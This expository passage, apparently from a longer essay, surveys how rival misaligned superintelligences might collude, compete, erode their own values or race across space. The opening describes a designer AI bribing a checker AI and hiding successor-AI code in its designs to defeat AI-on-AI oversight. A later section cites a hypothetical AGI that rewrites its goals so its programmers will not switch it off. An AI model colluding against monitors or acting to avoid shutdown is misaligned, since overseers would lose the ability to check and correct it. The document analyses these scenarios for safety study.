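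Point 35 concerns using one AI to check another. Suppose an AI that secretly wants staples designs microscopic machines, and an AI that secretly wants paperclips checks the designs. The designer could commit itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. It could also design the machines to contain hidden code for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the two AIs. The humans would not understand the offer, though the checker would.

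Humans could try to outbid the designer. Suppose they promise the checker 1 per cent of the universe for exposing the plot, while joining it would get the checker half the universe if the plot succeeded and nothing if it failed. If the checker's utility is proportional to its resources, joining is better for it whenever the chance of success is above 2 per cent. If its utility grows with the square root of its resources, the chance must be above 14 per cent.

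Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such rewards would work for long. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* describes children who govern a city of sociopaths and pay informers from a treasure chest. The payments work until the sociopaths can take the chest. Misaligned AIs would have an especially strong reason to collude just before humans obtained an aligned superintelligence, since that could be their last chance to take power.

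Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can design systems in which collusion fails. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates his argument, from a 2019 report, that collusion is easier among a few similar agents that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and can succeed without everyone's help. He would therefore use many different systems with opposing tasks, restrict their communication and give each only the information it needs. Some would propose answers and others would look for faults, so one honest critic could expose a deception.

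If ten critics each had an independent 20 per cent chance of exposing a plot, the chance of at least one exposing it would be 89 per cent. If all ten were copies that made the same choice, the chance would still be only 20 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares object that critics clever enough to understand every trick may also be clever enough to betray us.

Part of this disagreement comes from considering different kinds of system. Drexler's systems answer questions, while humans choose the plans and assign specialised AIs to carry them out. The paperclip maker and the pi calculator are independent agents that can talk freely and watch each other for years, which makes collusion easier. Drexler's design might help people avoid creating such agents, but it would offer little protection once those agents owned the solar system.

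### Does the division of Africa show what would happen?

Some writers compare rival AIs to the European powers, which fought each other for centuries but divided most of Africa with little fighting among themselves. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, they agreed on rules for claiming African territory, with no African delegates present. An African ruler who expected protection from the laws that European states applied to each other would usually have been badly mistaken. A commenter on *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* similarly describes a developing country whose leader tries to play two industrial powers against each other. The powers communicate better with each other than with the leader, and see through the scheme.

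The comparison shows that rivals can agree at a weaker party's expense without sharing the goal of destroying it. But the partition of Africa took place during a long peace between the great powers. When Britain and France were fighting over North America in the eighteenth century, both wanted Native American allies, which gave those allies some bargaining power. The allies lost much of it when France gave up its mainland territories in 1763. This suggests that rivalry can protect a weaker party, but that the protection can end when the rivals reach a settlement.

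Some weaker states kept their independence. Ethiopia bought European rifles and defeated Italy at Adwa in 1896. Siam, which lay between British and French territory, lost land but survived, partly because both powers found a buffer useful. Humans might find these successes hard to repeat. Ethiopian soldiers could use European rifles, but people might be unable to use a weapon that only a superintelligence understood. A less capable AI would have a better chance, since it might be able to run a stronger AI's software.

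The analogy may also make survival seem too likely. Colonial powers usually wanted workers and customers, and they needed the same air and food as the people they ruled. An AI might need none of these. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* claims that power-seeking agents with different goals usually settle into mutual benefit, avoidance of conflict or indifference. But that claim concerns cases where every agent is powerful, and a superintelligence that was indifferent to humans could still harm them, for example by covering their farmland with solar panels.

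### Could the weak copy the strong?

Humans would be in a better position if they had AI that shared their aims. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) states a condition under which they could keep their share of influence. For any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the distant future, a similarly sized group of humans must have an equivalent strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources or power that people can use for many purposes, including ones they have not yet thought of.

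Suppose humans with aligned AI control 99 per cent of resources, and an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI, and each group could follow a strategy equivalent to the AI's. If all 100 parties do equally well on average, humans keep 99 per cent. This is called strategy-stealing, after proofs about certain symmetrical games in which one player can use any winning strategy that the other might have, and it doesn't require stealing actual plans.

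Christiano offers this as an assumption for use in other arguments, and it has several important exceptions. If people can't build aligned AI of similar ability, they can't match the unaligned AI's planning. People may also spend most of their resources on the present. If they invest only a tenth of their 99 units in the distant future and the AI invests its whole unit, the human share of long-term investment is about 91 per cent. If they invest only a hundredth, it is just under half. Christiano describes the AI's higher rate of investment as a one-time advantage. Wei Dai replies that even a one-time loss could deprive humanity of much of the future's value.

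Dai also sees a conflict between keeping humans in control and competing well. An AI that defers to its users may repeat their mistakes, and users may reject a good strategy because they don't understand it. Christiano answers that users could ask the AI to gather resources and keep them in control of the results, and that the AI should act on what they would want after reflection. He still worries that people will hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

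Violence is another exception, because a hidden AI with 1 per cent of resources might kill the owners of the other 99 per cent before they knew it existed. An AI that could survive a poisoned atmosphere could also threaten to poison it, while humans could not safely make the same threat because they have bodies to protect.

The assumption is much less help to an agent that starts with almost nothing. A majority can copy a smaller rival's strategy by dividing into groups of the rival's size, but a small minority can't copy a strategy that requires a majority's resources. Suppose two agents with 90 and 10 units fight for everything. If their chances of winning are proportional to their resources, the smaller one wins 10 per cent of the time. If the chances are proportional to the squares of their resources, it wins only about 1.2 per cent of the time. Even when shares persist, an agent that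 starts with a millionth of the resources keeps only a millionth, and the third AI still has nothing.

### Are many powers better if none shares your values?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers someone whose exact values are shared by no one with power. He starts from the idea that values are fragile, meaning that a future shaped intensely by one set of values may be nearly worthless by the standards of a slightly different set. If a universe full of paperclips is worthless to you, one divided between paperclips, staples and thumbtacks may be no better.

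Carlsmith notes that many people still expect a balance of power to help, and he considers two possible reasons. Rivals might prevent each other from pursuing their goals to extremes, or their interactions might produce something healthier than a set of separate empires. Neither idea is developed enough to convince him, though he thinks the second deserves more study. More powers also make it more likely that one shares your values, but an exact match could still be very unlikely.

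His doubt is weaker if survival is enough for you. Suppose each of twenty powers has an independent 5 per cent chance of caring enough about humans to give them a small reserve. The chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. But if each also had an independent 5 per cent chance of wanting to harm humans, the chance of at least one enemy would also be 64 per cent. Whether more powers would help then depends on whether a reserve is easier to protect than to destroy.

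### What could secure a share?

A weak party could earn a share by being useful, but only while it stays useful. Wu estimates that the 2016 version of the Go program AlphaGo used more than 164,000 watts, compared with about 20 for a human brain. A later version ran on four specialised chips. Humans could trade profitably with AIs as long as human work was worth more than the resources needed to keep humans alive, but better machines could end that advantage.

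A credible threat could win concessions for a weak party even if it had no hope of winning a conflict. If humans could destroy 1 per cent of what the AIs wanted, the AIs would lose less by giving them slightly under 1 per cent than by suffering the damage. The AIs might lose even less by disarming them. A less capable AI could make itself harder to disarm by hiding copies of itself, but an agent that does not yet exist cannot make threats.

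A law could help weaker agents that arrive later if it reserved territory for them before anyone claimed the rest. Strong agents would still have to enforce the reservation once weaker agents could no longer insist on it. They might do so if the same law settled their own borders and renegotiating one clause would put the others in doubt.

A strong party that cares about weaker ones needs no payment or threat to protect them, and it might give up very little by doing so. But it would protect what it cares about, which may differ from what they want. People who save an endangered species often decide where the animals live and which ones breed. Similarly, a superintelligence that was fond of humans might keep them safe but never let them build the third AI.

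## Could competition wear away the values of the competitors themselves?

The paperclip maker could win or settle every dispute with its rivals and still end up making hardly any paperclips. Each paperclip uses metal that could have gone into a factory. A rival that wants only more factories can put all its metal into them, so it grows a little faster. Over a long contest, that small difference can decide who owns nearly everything.

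### What a tenth of income costs

Suppose two agents start with equal holdings, and each earns 10 per cent on them in every period. One reinvests everything. The paperclip maker turns a tenth of its income into paperclips and reinvests the rest, so its holdings grow by 9 per cent. After *n* periods, its share of the total is

1 / (1 + (1.10/1.09)^*n*).

That comes to 29 per cent after 100 periods and about 1 per cent after 500. The paperclip maker's values directed a smaller and smaller part of what happened, even though nobody attacked it and it never stopped wanting paperclips.

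The loss is only relative until the matter runs out. After 100 periods, the paperclip maker owns about 5,500 times what it started with, which would be plenty for an agent with modest goals. But if both agents start with a billion-kilogram colony on Mercury and grow until they have used the whole planet, the race lasts about 350 periods and the paperclip maker ends up with roughly 4 per cent of the planet. If there were only enough metal for a thousand such colonies, it would end up with about 35 per cent.

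It also matters whether the spending grows with the agent's income. If the paperclip maker spent a fixed amount each period, equal to a tenth of its first-period income, its share would never fall below 47 per cent. A goal that needs a fixed amount therefore survives this kind of competition far better than one that takes a fixed fraction of income.

Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* describes two ways competition could erode human values. In one scenario, human minds running as software hand more of their thinking to standard modules that do each task better, until nothing in the system is conscious. In the other, minds stay conscious but give up humour, play, art and friendship because constant work is more competitive. People may have evolved some of these pleasures, such as dancing, partly to show off abilities that are hard to fake, and a mind that could prove its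 abilities by letting an auditor inspect its code might not need them.

Bostrom argues that under some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits are rewarded. In the example above, taxing the agent that spends nothing on paperclips a tenth of its income would slow its growth to 9 per cent and hold the shares steady, provided someone could collect the tax from a superintelligence.

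### Selection among AI systems

This process could begin well before anyone builds a superintelligence. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues from the premises that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this.

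For the first premise, he uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require DNA, so they can apply to AI systems, which differ in their goals and abilities. Developers build new systems from old ones, and customers copy or buy some more than others.

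Hendrycks's argument for the second premise starts with one company that tells its AI agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent may rarely break the law, but it can do so whenever that would benefit it. If agents like it spread 5 per cent more in each generation than the strictly lawful ones, the lawful ones would fall from half of the population to about 8 per cent after 50 generations. Hendrycks points out that 50 human generations take more than a thousand years, whereas several generations of AI could pass in minutes.

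Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, however, and they don't determine which traits selection will favour. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology, and Google's Chrome spread because people found it useful. If courts and customers reliably punished lawbreaking, selection would favour lawful agents. Hendrycks answers that merely looking useful can also help a system spread, and that people will have less say over the next generation once AIs are designing it.

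The argument is also somewhat weaker for superintelligences. If a paperclip maker has a trillion identical copies that each check themselves for errors, selection has very little variation to act on within the paperclip maker's territory. Selection could still act between it and its rivals, but if there are only two or three rivals, chance and the size of their first factories may matter more than their values.

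### Changing goals to win allies

An agent can also lose its values by rewriting them to please others. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical paperclip maker that does this one step at a time. It first gives half the weight in its utility function to its programmers' wishes, so that they won't switch it off. It then adds the welfare of humanity and a strong aversion to giving in to blackmail. With each change, it expects to get more paperclips than it would otherwise. Much later, among thousands of equally powerful rivals, it gives paperclips only a small percentage of the weight.

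How far an AGI goes depends on its company. If it is by far the strongest agent around, it has no reason to change. If it faces a few strong peers, it will probably change somewhat. Miller and colleagues expect it to give up almost everything in an environment with four features:

1. Many AGIs compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
2. An AGI that is slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies.
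3. All of them have the same technology.
4. They do not coordinate to reduce the competition.

In the model, the AGIs meet in random pairs every day and play a game in which both gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. An AGI can reliably show that it will cooperate only through its utility function, which the other can observe. Let *p* be the fraction of the weight an AGI devotes to influencing others, and 1 − *p* the fraction left for everything else it wants. A higher *p* brings in more resources.

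If every AGI has a *p* of 0.5, one that moves to 0.51 becomes a slightly better ally and attracts resources that the others need to survive, so they must match it or die. Then another AGI moves to 0.52, and the process stops only when *p* is close to 1.

One of the three teaches this logic to his students with a story about Lord Voldemort, who offers to free 70 per cent of the people in a starving city from the need to eat, choosing those who have mutilated themselves the most. If the winners ended up much better off than the dead, some of the losers would have hurt themselves a little more to take their places. The citizens therefore either accept death or mutilate themselves almost to the point of death. They could avoid this with a binding limit on self-mutilation, and the AGIs could likewise agree on a maximum for *p*. Miller and colleagues are unsure whether such an agreement would hold,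 because an AGI might cheat by showing its altered goals to only one neighbour.

The near-total sacrifice follows quite directly from the four conditions, and early superintelligences would probably not meet them. If one agent had a lead of several months, the agents would not have the same technology, and a slightly slower agent would not die while most of the solar system was still unclaimed. The conditions look more plausible after technology has stopped improving and the agents have claimed everything. Even then, the fourth condition requires that the agents fail to reach an agreement, and nothing in the model explains why they would fail.

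A few voluntary changes could still do a lot of damage to an agent's original values. Suppose the paperclip maker allies with a thumbtack maker, and both adopt a goal that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a third AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They may agree, because under their shared goal the extra thumbtacks could make up for the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maker would then want to rid the universe of paperclips, even though it had agreed to both changes.

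The AI could have prevented this by including a clause in its first goal change that forbade any later change unless it also benefited the original goal. Miller and colleagues think that such clauses would usually keep the weight on paperclips above zero. But an ally may trust a partner less if the partner's new goals come with conditions. A small weight might also result in no paperclips, just as a weight of 0.3 could leave the blue AI with no blue clips after a merger.

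### Could an agent compete now and pursue its values later?

A capable agent would foresee this. If making paperclips now would leave it with fewer in the end, the paperclip maker can behave exactly like its growth-only rival until the contest is over, and make its paperclips then. By growing at 10 per cent per period for 100 periods and then converting everything, it could use about 13,800 times its original stock of metal, compared with only about 6,100 times if it makes paperclips all along and converts what is left at the end.

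This reply separates what an agent wants from how well it competes. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, traces it to Carl Shulman, who compared two space-faring civilisations. Assadi notes that groups whose values would hold them back in competition could compete hard in the short run and act on those values once they were safe. Selection would then favour patience, which is compatible with almost any final goal.

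The reply works only if the agent keeps its values while it waits. Human values change between generations partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi points out that an AGI need not age, can store its goals with error correction, and can return to an earlier version of itself if its goals drift.

An agent that is still improving has to redesign itself many times, and each redesign might change what it wants. Suppose a redesign takes ten days and makes an agent 20 per cent more powerful, and checking that the new version still wants paperclips takes one more day. After 1,100 days, an agent that always checks has completed 100 redesigns and one that never checks has completed 110, which makes the second about six times as powerful. Similarly, an agent that fears its distant copies will come to want other things may send out fewer of them. Some countries that lost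 control of their colonies still spread their language and customs further than more cautious neighbours did.

An agent that wants to make paperclips would gain nothing by building successors without checking that they share its values if a later successor wanted something else. Skipping the checks benefits only agents that are content for any successor to have power, whatever it values. Whether such agents would take over depends on how many resources the checks use, and on whether careful agents can catch up once technology stops improving.

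The waiting agent must also know when to stop waiting. If its rivals could attack at any time, it has to keep putting resources into weapons and may never get to make paperclips. An impatient agent might not wait even if it could. An agent that spends a million years acting as though it wanted only growth might also come to want growth for its own sake, especially if each version that leaned that way did slightly better than the last.

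### Which values stay at a disadvantage?

In a July 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that people often treat as one (Carlsmith, 2025, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*). The first is wasteful races, such as arms races, which leave every participant worse off than some available alternative. He is fairly optimistic that better technology will help the participants agree to stop, since none of them wants the waste. He thinks the second problem is harder, because some values may be at a disadvantage even when there is no waste to avoid. If so, the strategy-stealing assumption, that people with aligned AI can match whatever an unaligned AI does, would be false.

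His extreme case is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. The paperclip maker would not, because it wants the metal. Two paperclip makers racing each other could agree to slow down, but neither could make that deal with a locust-like agent, because that agent likes the race.

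Most of Carlsmith's other examples are less exotic, and postponement helps with some of them more than others.

| What the agent values | Why it may fall behind | Would waiting help? |
|---|---|---|
| Making paperclips | Metal for paperclips can't build factories | Yes, if the contest ends |
| Never lying or stealing | Rivals have more options | No, because the rule applies during the contest |
| Preventing suffering | The most productive methods may cause it | Only if later benefits can make up for it |
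| Protecting living people | They need food, air and defence now | No, because they would die |
| Keeping its values unchanged | Checking each successor takes time | No, because the drift happens during the wait |
| Thinking before acting | Less cautious rivals move first | Partly, if it can put off some decisions |

The clearest case is a rule against a useful tactic, such as lying, because an agent that puts off being honest is not honest. Such a rule sometimes helps the agent, since others will make deals with an agent that they can see is unable to break its word. Miller and colleagues give an example in which it can hurt. An agent holds a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and only raid the fields if it can't tell which it faces. An agent known to be unable to lie will announce that its castle is strong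 whenever that is true, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If the agent loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 20 when the fields are raided, an honest agent loses 50 on average, while an agent that can lie, and so isn't believed, loses 20. If the agent loses only 30 when the castle is destroyed, the honest agent loses 15 on average and does better than the liar.

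Protecting people cannot wait either, but it may take few resources. Humans need roughly the same amount of food and air however large the economy becomes, so looking after them would take a fixed amount, which is only a limited share of a growing superintelligence's resources. The danger is greater if rivals can threaten the people, or if the population grows as fast as the economy.

Carlsmith acknowledges that the locusts are a slightly unfair example, because he chose a rival that wants exactly what the others would agree to avoid. A dishonest rival could still have handicaps of its own. Competitiveness also depends on the setting, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. The argument therefore shows that some possible agent could outcompete humane values, but not that anyone will build it. Carlsmith still thinks milder versions deserve attention, because an agent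 slightly more willing to value growth for its own sake may gain a slight advantage.

### Would the survivors be so bad?

Some people doubt that harsh competition would destroy everything worth having. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge (2025) argues that human values are not arbitrary and evolved through Malthusian competition, in which populations grow until limited resources stop them. Such competition might produce something similar to love and curiosity again if it produced them once.

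Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously. Agents that only wanted to expand would still have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would be highly intelligent, and any mind that can model itself might be conscious. He is less hopeful about kindness. Human evolution rewarded cooperation among people of roughly similar strength, which gives no reason to expect superintelligences to be kind to creatures with nothing to offer them. Competition could therefore produce rich and happy minds that let everyone else's values disappear, and the paperclip maker would not care whether its successors were happy.

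### What could stop the selection?

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. A compromise that the leading powers would have accepted beforehand does not count. His main historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but the same land supported more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming.

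He identifies three conditions, any one of which could in principle prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that nobody wants. Strong coordination among many powers could do the same without a central authority. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, for example, shared out their fishing grounds by drawing lots and policed the system themselves. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each group could safely ignore its competitors. Similarly, the people of the Andaman Islands kept hunting and gathering partly because farmers could not reach them.

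If none of the three safeguards holds, Assadi finds it hard to see how anyone could stop the selection. If no one could, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least the product of three probabilities: that there is no world government, that there is no strong coordination given no world government, and that defence has no strong advantage given neither of the others. If each of these is 50 per cent, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5 per cent. To get this minimum below 1 per cent, someone would have to be nearly 80 per cent confident of a safeguard at every stage.

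Selection looks weak today. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which is probably bad for their economies, yet those countries still exist. Assadi argues that this freedom to keep uncompetitive policies may be temporary, because it depends on two conditions. People are now far richer than they need to be to survive, and technology changes too quickly for the most competitive institutions of any one period to spread everywhere. If growth and invention eventually reach their limits, both conditions could end.

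The estimate is also a minimum because the safeguards can fail. A world government might last a million years and then break up, leaving billions of years for competition among its successors. It might also use its power badly. A strong defensive advantage is a safeguard that works without a ruler. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought such an advantage about 80 per cent likely in space, and concluded that leaving locusts alone would lose perhaps 20 per cent of the future's value. But strong defences would protect whatever their owners did behind them, including things others would find horrifying.

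Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require much control over competition, at least when it involves locust-like agents, and this conclusion frightens him. He compares it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. A power that tried to stop anyone from building locust-like agents would have to judge which new minds were dangerous before they had done anything.

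## Would a race across space destroy what is raced for?

The paperclip maker, unlike a locust-like agent, would rather keep a galaxy than burn it for speed. But if the pi calculator is heading for the same stars, and whoever arrives first keeps them, the paperclip maker may have to burn a lot of metal as fuel to avoid coming second. If both do this, they could end up with much less than if they had divided the stars peacefully.

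### Life at the frontier

In Hanson's 1998 model, space is a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A seed is a probe that lands at an oasis, grows a colony from what it finds there and launches more seeds. There are no property rights, so the first seed to land at an oasis takes it. Colonists choose how long to grow before launching, how many seeds to send, how fast and how far to send them, and how heavily to shield them.

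Suppose a colony has resources *R* to spend on seeds, each seed costs *C*, and one seed in *A* survives the trip. On average, the number of its seeds that survive is

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*).

If the colony can launch a thousand seeds and one in a hundred survives, *G* is 10. Frontier colonists with a *G* of 10 could launch earlier or fly faster and accept heavier losses, and those who did would become the new frontier. *G* would keep falling until it reached 1, below which the line would die out. At that point, a frontier colony that launches a thousand seeds loses 999 of them on average.

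The same pressure makes shielding very valuable. If one plain seed in a trillion survives a trip, and better shielding halves the risk at every point along the way, one shielded seed in a million survives. A colony would spend up to a million times as many resources on each shielded seed.

The settlers in Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* take what they can use quickly and then move on, so they could leave large resources unused, although the paper's title suggests that the race would consume nearly everything. Hanson doesn't estimate what fraction they destroy. A decade later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, he compared the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and hardly touches the tree trunks.

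The resources that the frontier passes by could still be used. If frontier colonists occasionally left a few settlers behind, those settlers could develop the oasis and then spread to the empty oases around it. Leaving settlers would take so few resources that selection at the frontier would only weakly disfavor it. The settlers would have whatever goals the colonists gave them, so an AI that wants to make paperclips could race as hard as any other and still leave a small paperclip factory at each star.

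This version of Carl Shulman's strategy, competing first and pursuing one's values later, would barely slow a probe. The probe must carry computers, maps and factory designs anyway, and an instruction to make paperclips once the race is over would add almost nothing to its mass. If the instruction slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years, and random delays along the way would matter more. The expansion of the universe also puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race would end before such tiny differences could add up.

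Hanson's selection effect needs many generations of settlement. If seeds travel 100 light-years at a time, crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide takes a thousand generations. But if a probe can fly straight to any star in the galaxy, one or two generations are enough, and faster types have little time to displace slower ones. Hanson assumes that no seed can quickly and reliably travel a million light-years in one voyage, and that technology has nearly stopped improving. He thinks there is at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years.

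### What speed costs

A probe of mass *m* travelling at speed *v* has a kinetic energy of (γ − 1)*mc*², where *c* is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). Its rest energy, *mc*², is the energy its matter would release if all of it could be converted to energy.

| Speed | Kinetic energy ÷ rest energy | Years behind light after a million light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9*c* | 1.3 | 111,000 |
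| 0.99*c* | 6.1 | 10,100 |
| 0.999*c* | 21.4 | 1,000 |
| 0.9999*c* | 69.7 | 100 |

Going from 0.99*c* to 0.999*c* takes three and a half times as much energy, and the probe arrives about 9,100 years earlier per million light-years. Going from 0.999*c* to 0.9999*c* more than triples the energy and saves only about 900 years, which leaves the probe 100 years behind light. A rival that launched more than a century after a probe moving at 0.9999*c* could therefore not overtake it within a million light-years, however much energy it used. Over a billion light-years, the probe would arrive 100,000 years behind light, so extra speed saves more time on longer trips.

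In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) calculates how fast a civilisation could send probes if it could convert matter into energy perfectly. If it turns a fraction *f* of its resources into probes and uses the rest to launch them, γ is 1/*f*, and the probes travel at *c*√(1 − *f*²). Turning half the resources into probes gives a speed of 0.87*c*, while turning a tenth into probes gives 0.995*c* but only a fifth as many probes of the same size.

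The probes also have to stop. Even with a perfect engine, a probe that brakes under its own power must start with 3.7 times the mass of its payload to stop from 0.87*c*, and about 20 times the payload's mass to stop from 0.995*c*.

Dust also limits how fast a probe can safely travel. Sandberg compares the energy of an impact with the energy that holds the whole probe together, which for diamond is about 66 million joules per kilogram. By this rough measure, a 30-gram probe would break apart if it hit a 2.5-microgram grain at more than about 13 per cent of the speed of light. A 500-tonne probe could survive hitting the same grain at any speed it was likely to reach.

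Thin gas between the stars would also heat the probe. At 0.94*c*, the gas would deliver about 150 kilowatts to each square metre of the front surface, over a hundred times as much as sunlight delivers at Earth. A cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 0.997*c*, though a long, thin probe could go faster before getting that hot. Racers would therefore have reasons to build heavy, narrow probes, and beyond some speed they would gain little by adding more energy.

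Sandberg concludes that settling space at high speed would use up only a very small share of the resources within reach. By his method, the mass of one solar system could launch more than 5,000 tonnes of probes at 0.96*c* towards each of the roughly 10^22 stars in the reachable universe. Real engines would be less efficient than the perfect ones he assumes, but settlers would have to be extraordinarily inefficient to use a large part of what they gained on launches.

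### When the racers can see each other

A race can waste few resources and still leave one side with nothing. Suppose two groups set out from the same place at the same time, and each can see what the other is doing. The richer group sends probes of the same mass to the same destinations as the poorer one, and uses its extra resources to make them faster. In this simplest case, a group with 51 per cent of the resources reaches every star before a group with 49 per cent, so the poorer group's values could disappear from the rest of the universe without a battle.

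The poorer group could send very fast probes to a few good targets. If the richer group noticed, it could do the same and still win, so the poorer group's best hope is secrecy. The poorer group also gains when both sides reach the speed limit set by dust and heat, because the richer group can then no longer use its extra resources to arrive earlier. Each side might launch risky probes in the hope that the other's would fail on the way.

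Waiting can be a good strategy too. If better technology will increase a probe's speed from *v*₁ to *v*₂, a delay of *d* years pays for itself on a trip of length *L* when

*L*(1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂) > *d*.

On a trip of a billion light-years, a probe moving close to the speed of light would arrive about a year sooner if it were faster by one part in a billion, so a group could delay launch by a year to get that improvement and still arrive no later. Sandberg suggests that competing groups might therefore wait until technology stops improving. But the richer group would then win, which gives the poorer one a reason to launch early and in secret.

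Hanson thinks early rebels could be stopped only for a limited time. While the economy at home is growing quickly, a later and richer expedition can overrun them. Once growth slows, settlers moving outward fast enough are beyond the reach of threats and rewards from home. Any central authority would have to prevent competitive launches before then.

A group that starts more slowly can also win. In one of Sandberg's examples, the first group has 80 per cent of a solar system's resources and reaches a star 200 light-years away in 240 years, at 0.83*c*. The second group can manage only 0.55*c* and would need 361 years. If it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive in 214 years. Gathering resources for less than seven years doesn't give it enough fuel, and gathering them for more than 40 gives the first group too long a lead. The first group loses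 only because it ignores the nearby stars. Two careful groups would both try to take those stars, so the race for distant galaxies might begin with a race for the stars nearest the Sun.

### A contest for a galaxy

A simple contest shows why the racers might still burn a lot. Suppose the paperclip maker and the pi calculator each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each galaxy is worth 1. If the paperclip maker spends *x* on the race and the pi calculator spends *y*, the paperclip maker gets *x*/(*x* + *y*) of the second galaxy. It ends up with

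0.5 − *x* + *x*/(*x* + *y*).

Suppose the pi calculator spends 0.25. The paperclip maker then ends with 0.5 if it spends nothing, 0.725 if it spends 0.15, and about 0.733 if it spends 0.35. It does best by also spending 0.25, which leaves it with 0.75. The pi calculator faces the same choice, so each spends half of what it owns to win half of the second galaxy. If they had agreed to split that galaxy without a race, each would have ended with 1.

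The result depends heavily on how much extra spending helps. Suppose the shares depend on spending raised to a power *r*, so that the paperclip maker gets

*x*^*r* / (*x*^*r* + *y*^*r*).

In equilibrium, each side then spends *r*/4.

| *r* | Share won by outspending the rival two to one | Each side spends | Each side ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.025 | 0.975 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 0.125 | 0.875 |
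| 1 | 67% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The race wastes very little at *r* = 0.1, but at *r* = 2 each side burns everything it had and ends up no better off than if the second galaxy had never existed. Waste also grows with the number of rivals. If *n* equal agents each own enough to take part, together they burn a fraction *r*(*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize. Ten such agents burn 90 per cent of the prize at *r* = 1 and 9 per cent at *r* = 0.1.

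Much of the disagreement about wasteful settlement is about *r*. Those who expect little waste argue that near the speed of light, a huge increase in energy saves little time. That often won't change who arrives first, because one agent may be closer to the star or have launched earlier. Accidents on the way may also matter more than the resources either side commits.

The opposite view is that once speed stopped helping, agents could spend resources on more colony ships, or on warships to escort them. If every probe has the same chance of being the first to land safely, each agent's share is proportional to the number of probes it sends, so *r* is 1. Sandberg accepts that a racer at the speed limit might send extra probes as "lottery tickets", and that this could in principle use up any amount of resources.

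So the speed limit alone doesn't guarantee low waste. In the transparent race, tiny differences in resources decide the outcome, as if *r* were enormous, but spending on speed stops at the limit. Racers may then compete to send more probes if a thousand probes are much more likely to take a star than ten are. If one probe can settle a system and defend it within a few decades, the other 999 may add little.

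One participant in a 2026 forum debate initially thought Hanson was probably right that uncoordinated settlement would squander most of the galaxy. After looking into the question, they lowered the probability to about 30 per cent, while stressing how little anyone knows about it.

Both agents would prefer a deal to the race, though someone would have to enforce it on every probe. Its terms might be unfair. With *r* = 1, each side can get 0.75 by racing, so neither would accept a deal that gave it less than a quarter of the second galaxy. If the pi calculator commits to spending all of its 0.5 unless it gets its way, the paperclip maker can get only about 0.59 by racing and would accept as little as 9 per cent of the second galaxy. An agent whose half of the first galaxy was full of people it cared about could not safely make the same threat, because carrying it out would mean burning their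 home.

### How much could anyone burn in time?

The contest assumes that agents can burn everything they own before the race is over, which may be impossible. In a million years, the Sun gives off less than a ten-millionth of its mass as light. If a race lasted that long and settlers used all of a galaxy's starlight for launches, they would still leave nearly all of the galaxy's matter untouched. Hanson's models are compatible with losses that small.

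The loss could be much larger if agents learned to convert a star's matter into energy quickly. One theoretical method is to feed the matter to small black holes, which should radiate their mass away. A colony that had not overtaken any other could then use its whole star as fuel to send ships to the next unclaimed region.

The amount wasted also depends on whether the racers travel in one jump or many. Suppose the two agents, with half a galaxy each, compete for 100 galaxies at once, and *r* is 1. The prize is so large that each burns everything it owns, but together they burn only one galaxy out of 101, or about 1 per cent. Now suppose they compete for the same 100 galaxies one after another. They burn half a galaxy's worth in each contest, so by the end they have burnt 50 out of 101. Direct flights to distant galaxies would therefore waste much less than a chain of local races.

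The expansion of the universe gives long-distance travellers some reason to stop. Sandberg reports that a probe accelerated only at launch, to 0.5*c*, could get about 4 billion light-years away, while one that stopped every billion years to accelerate again could get about 7.5 billion. These few stops would give rivals more opportunities to fight over resources, though far fewer than hopping from star to star would.

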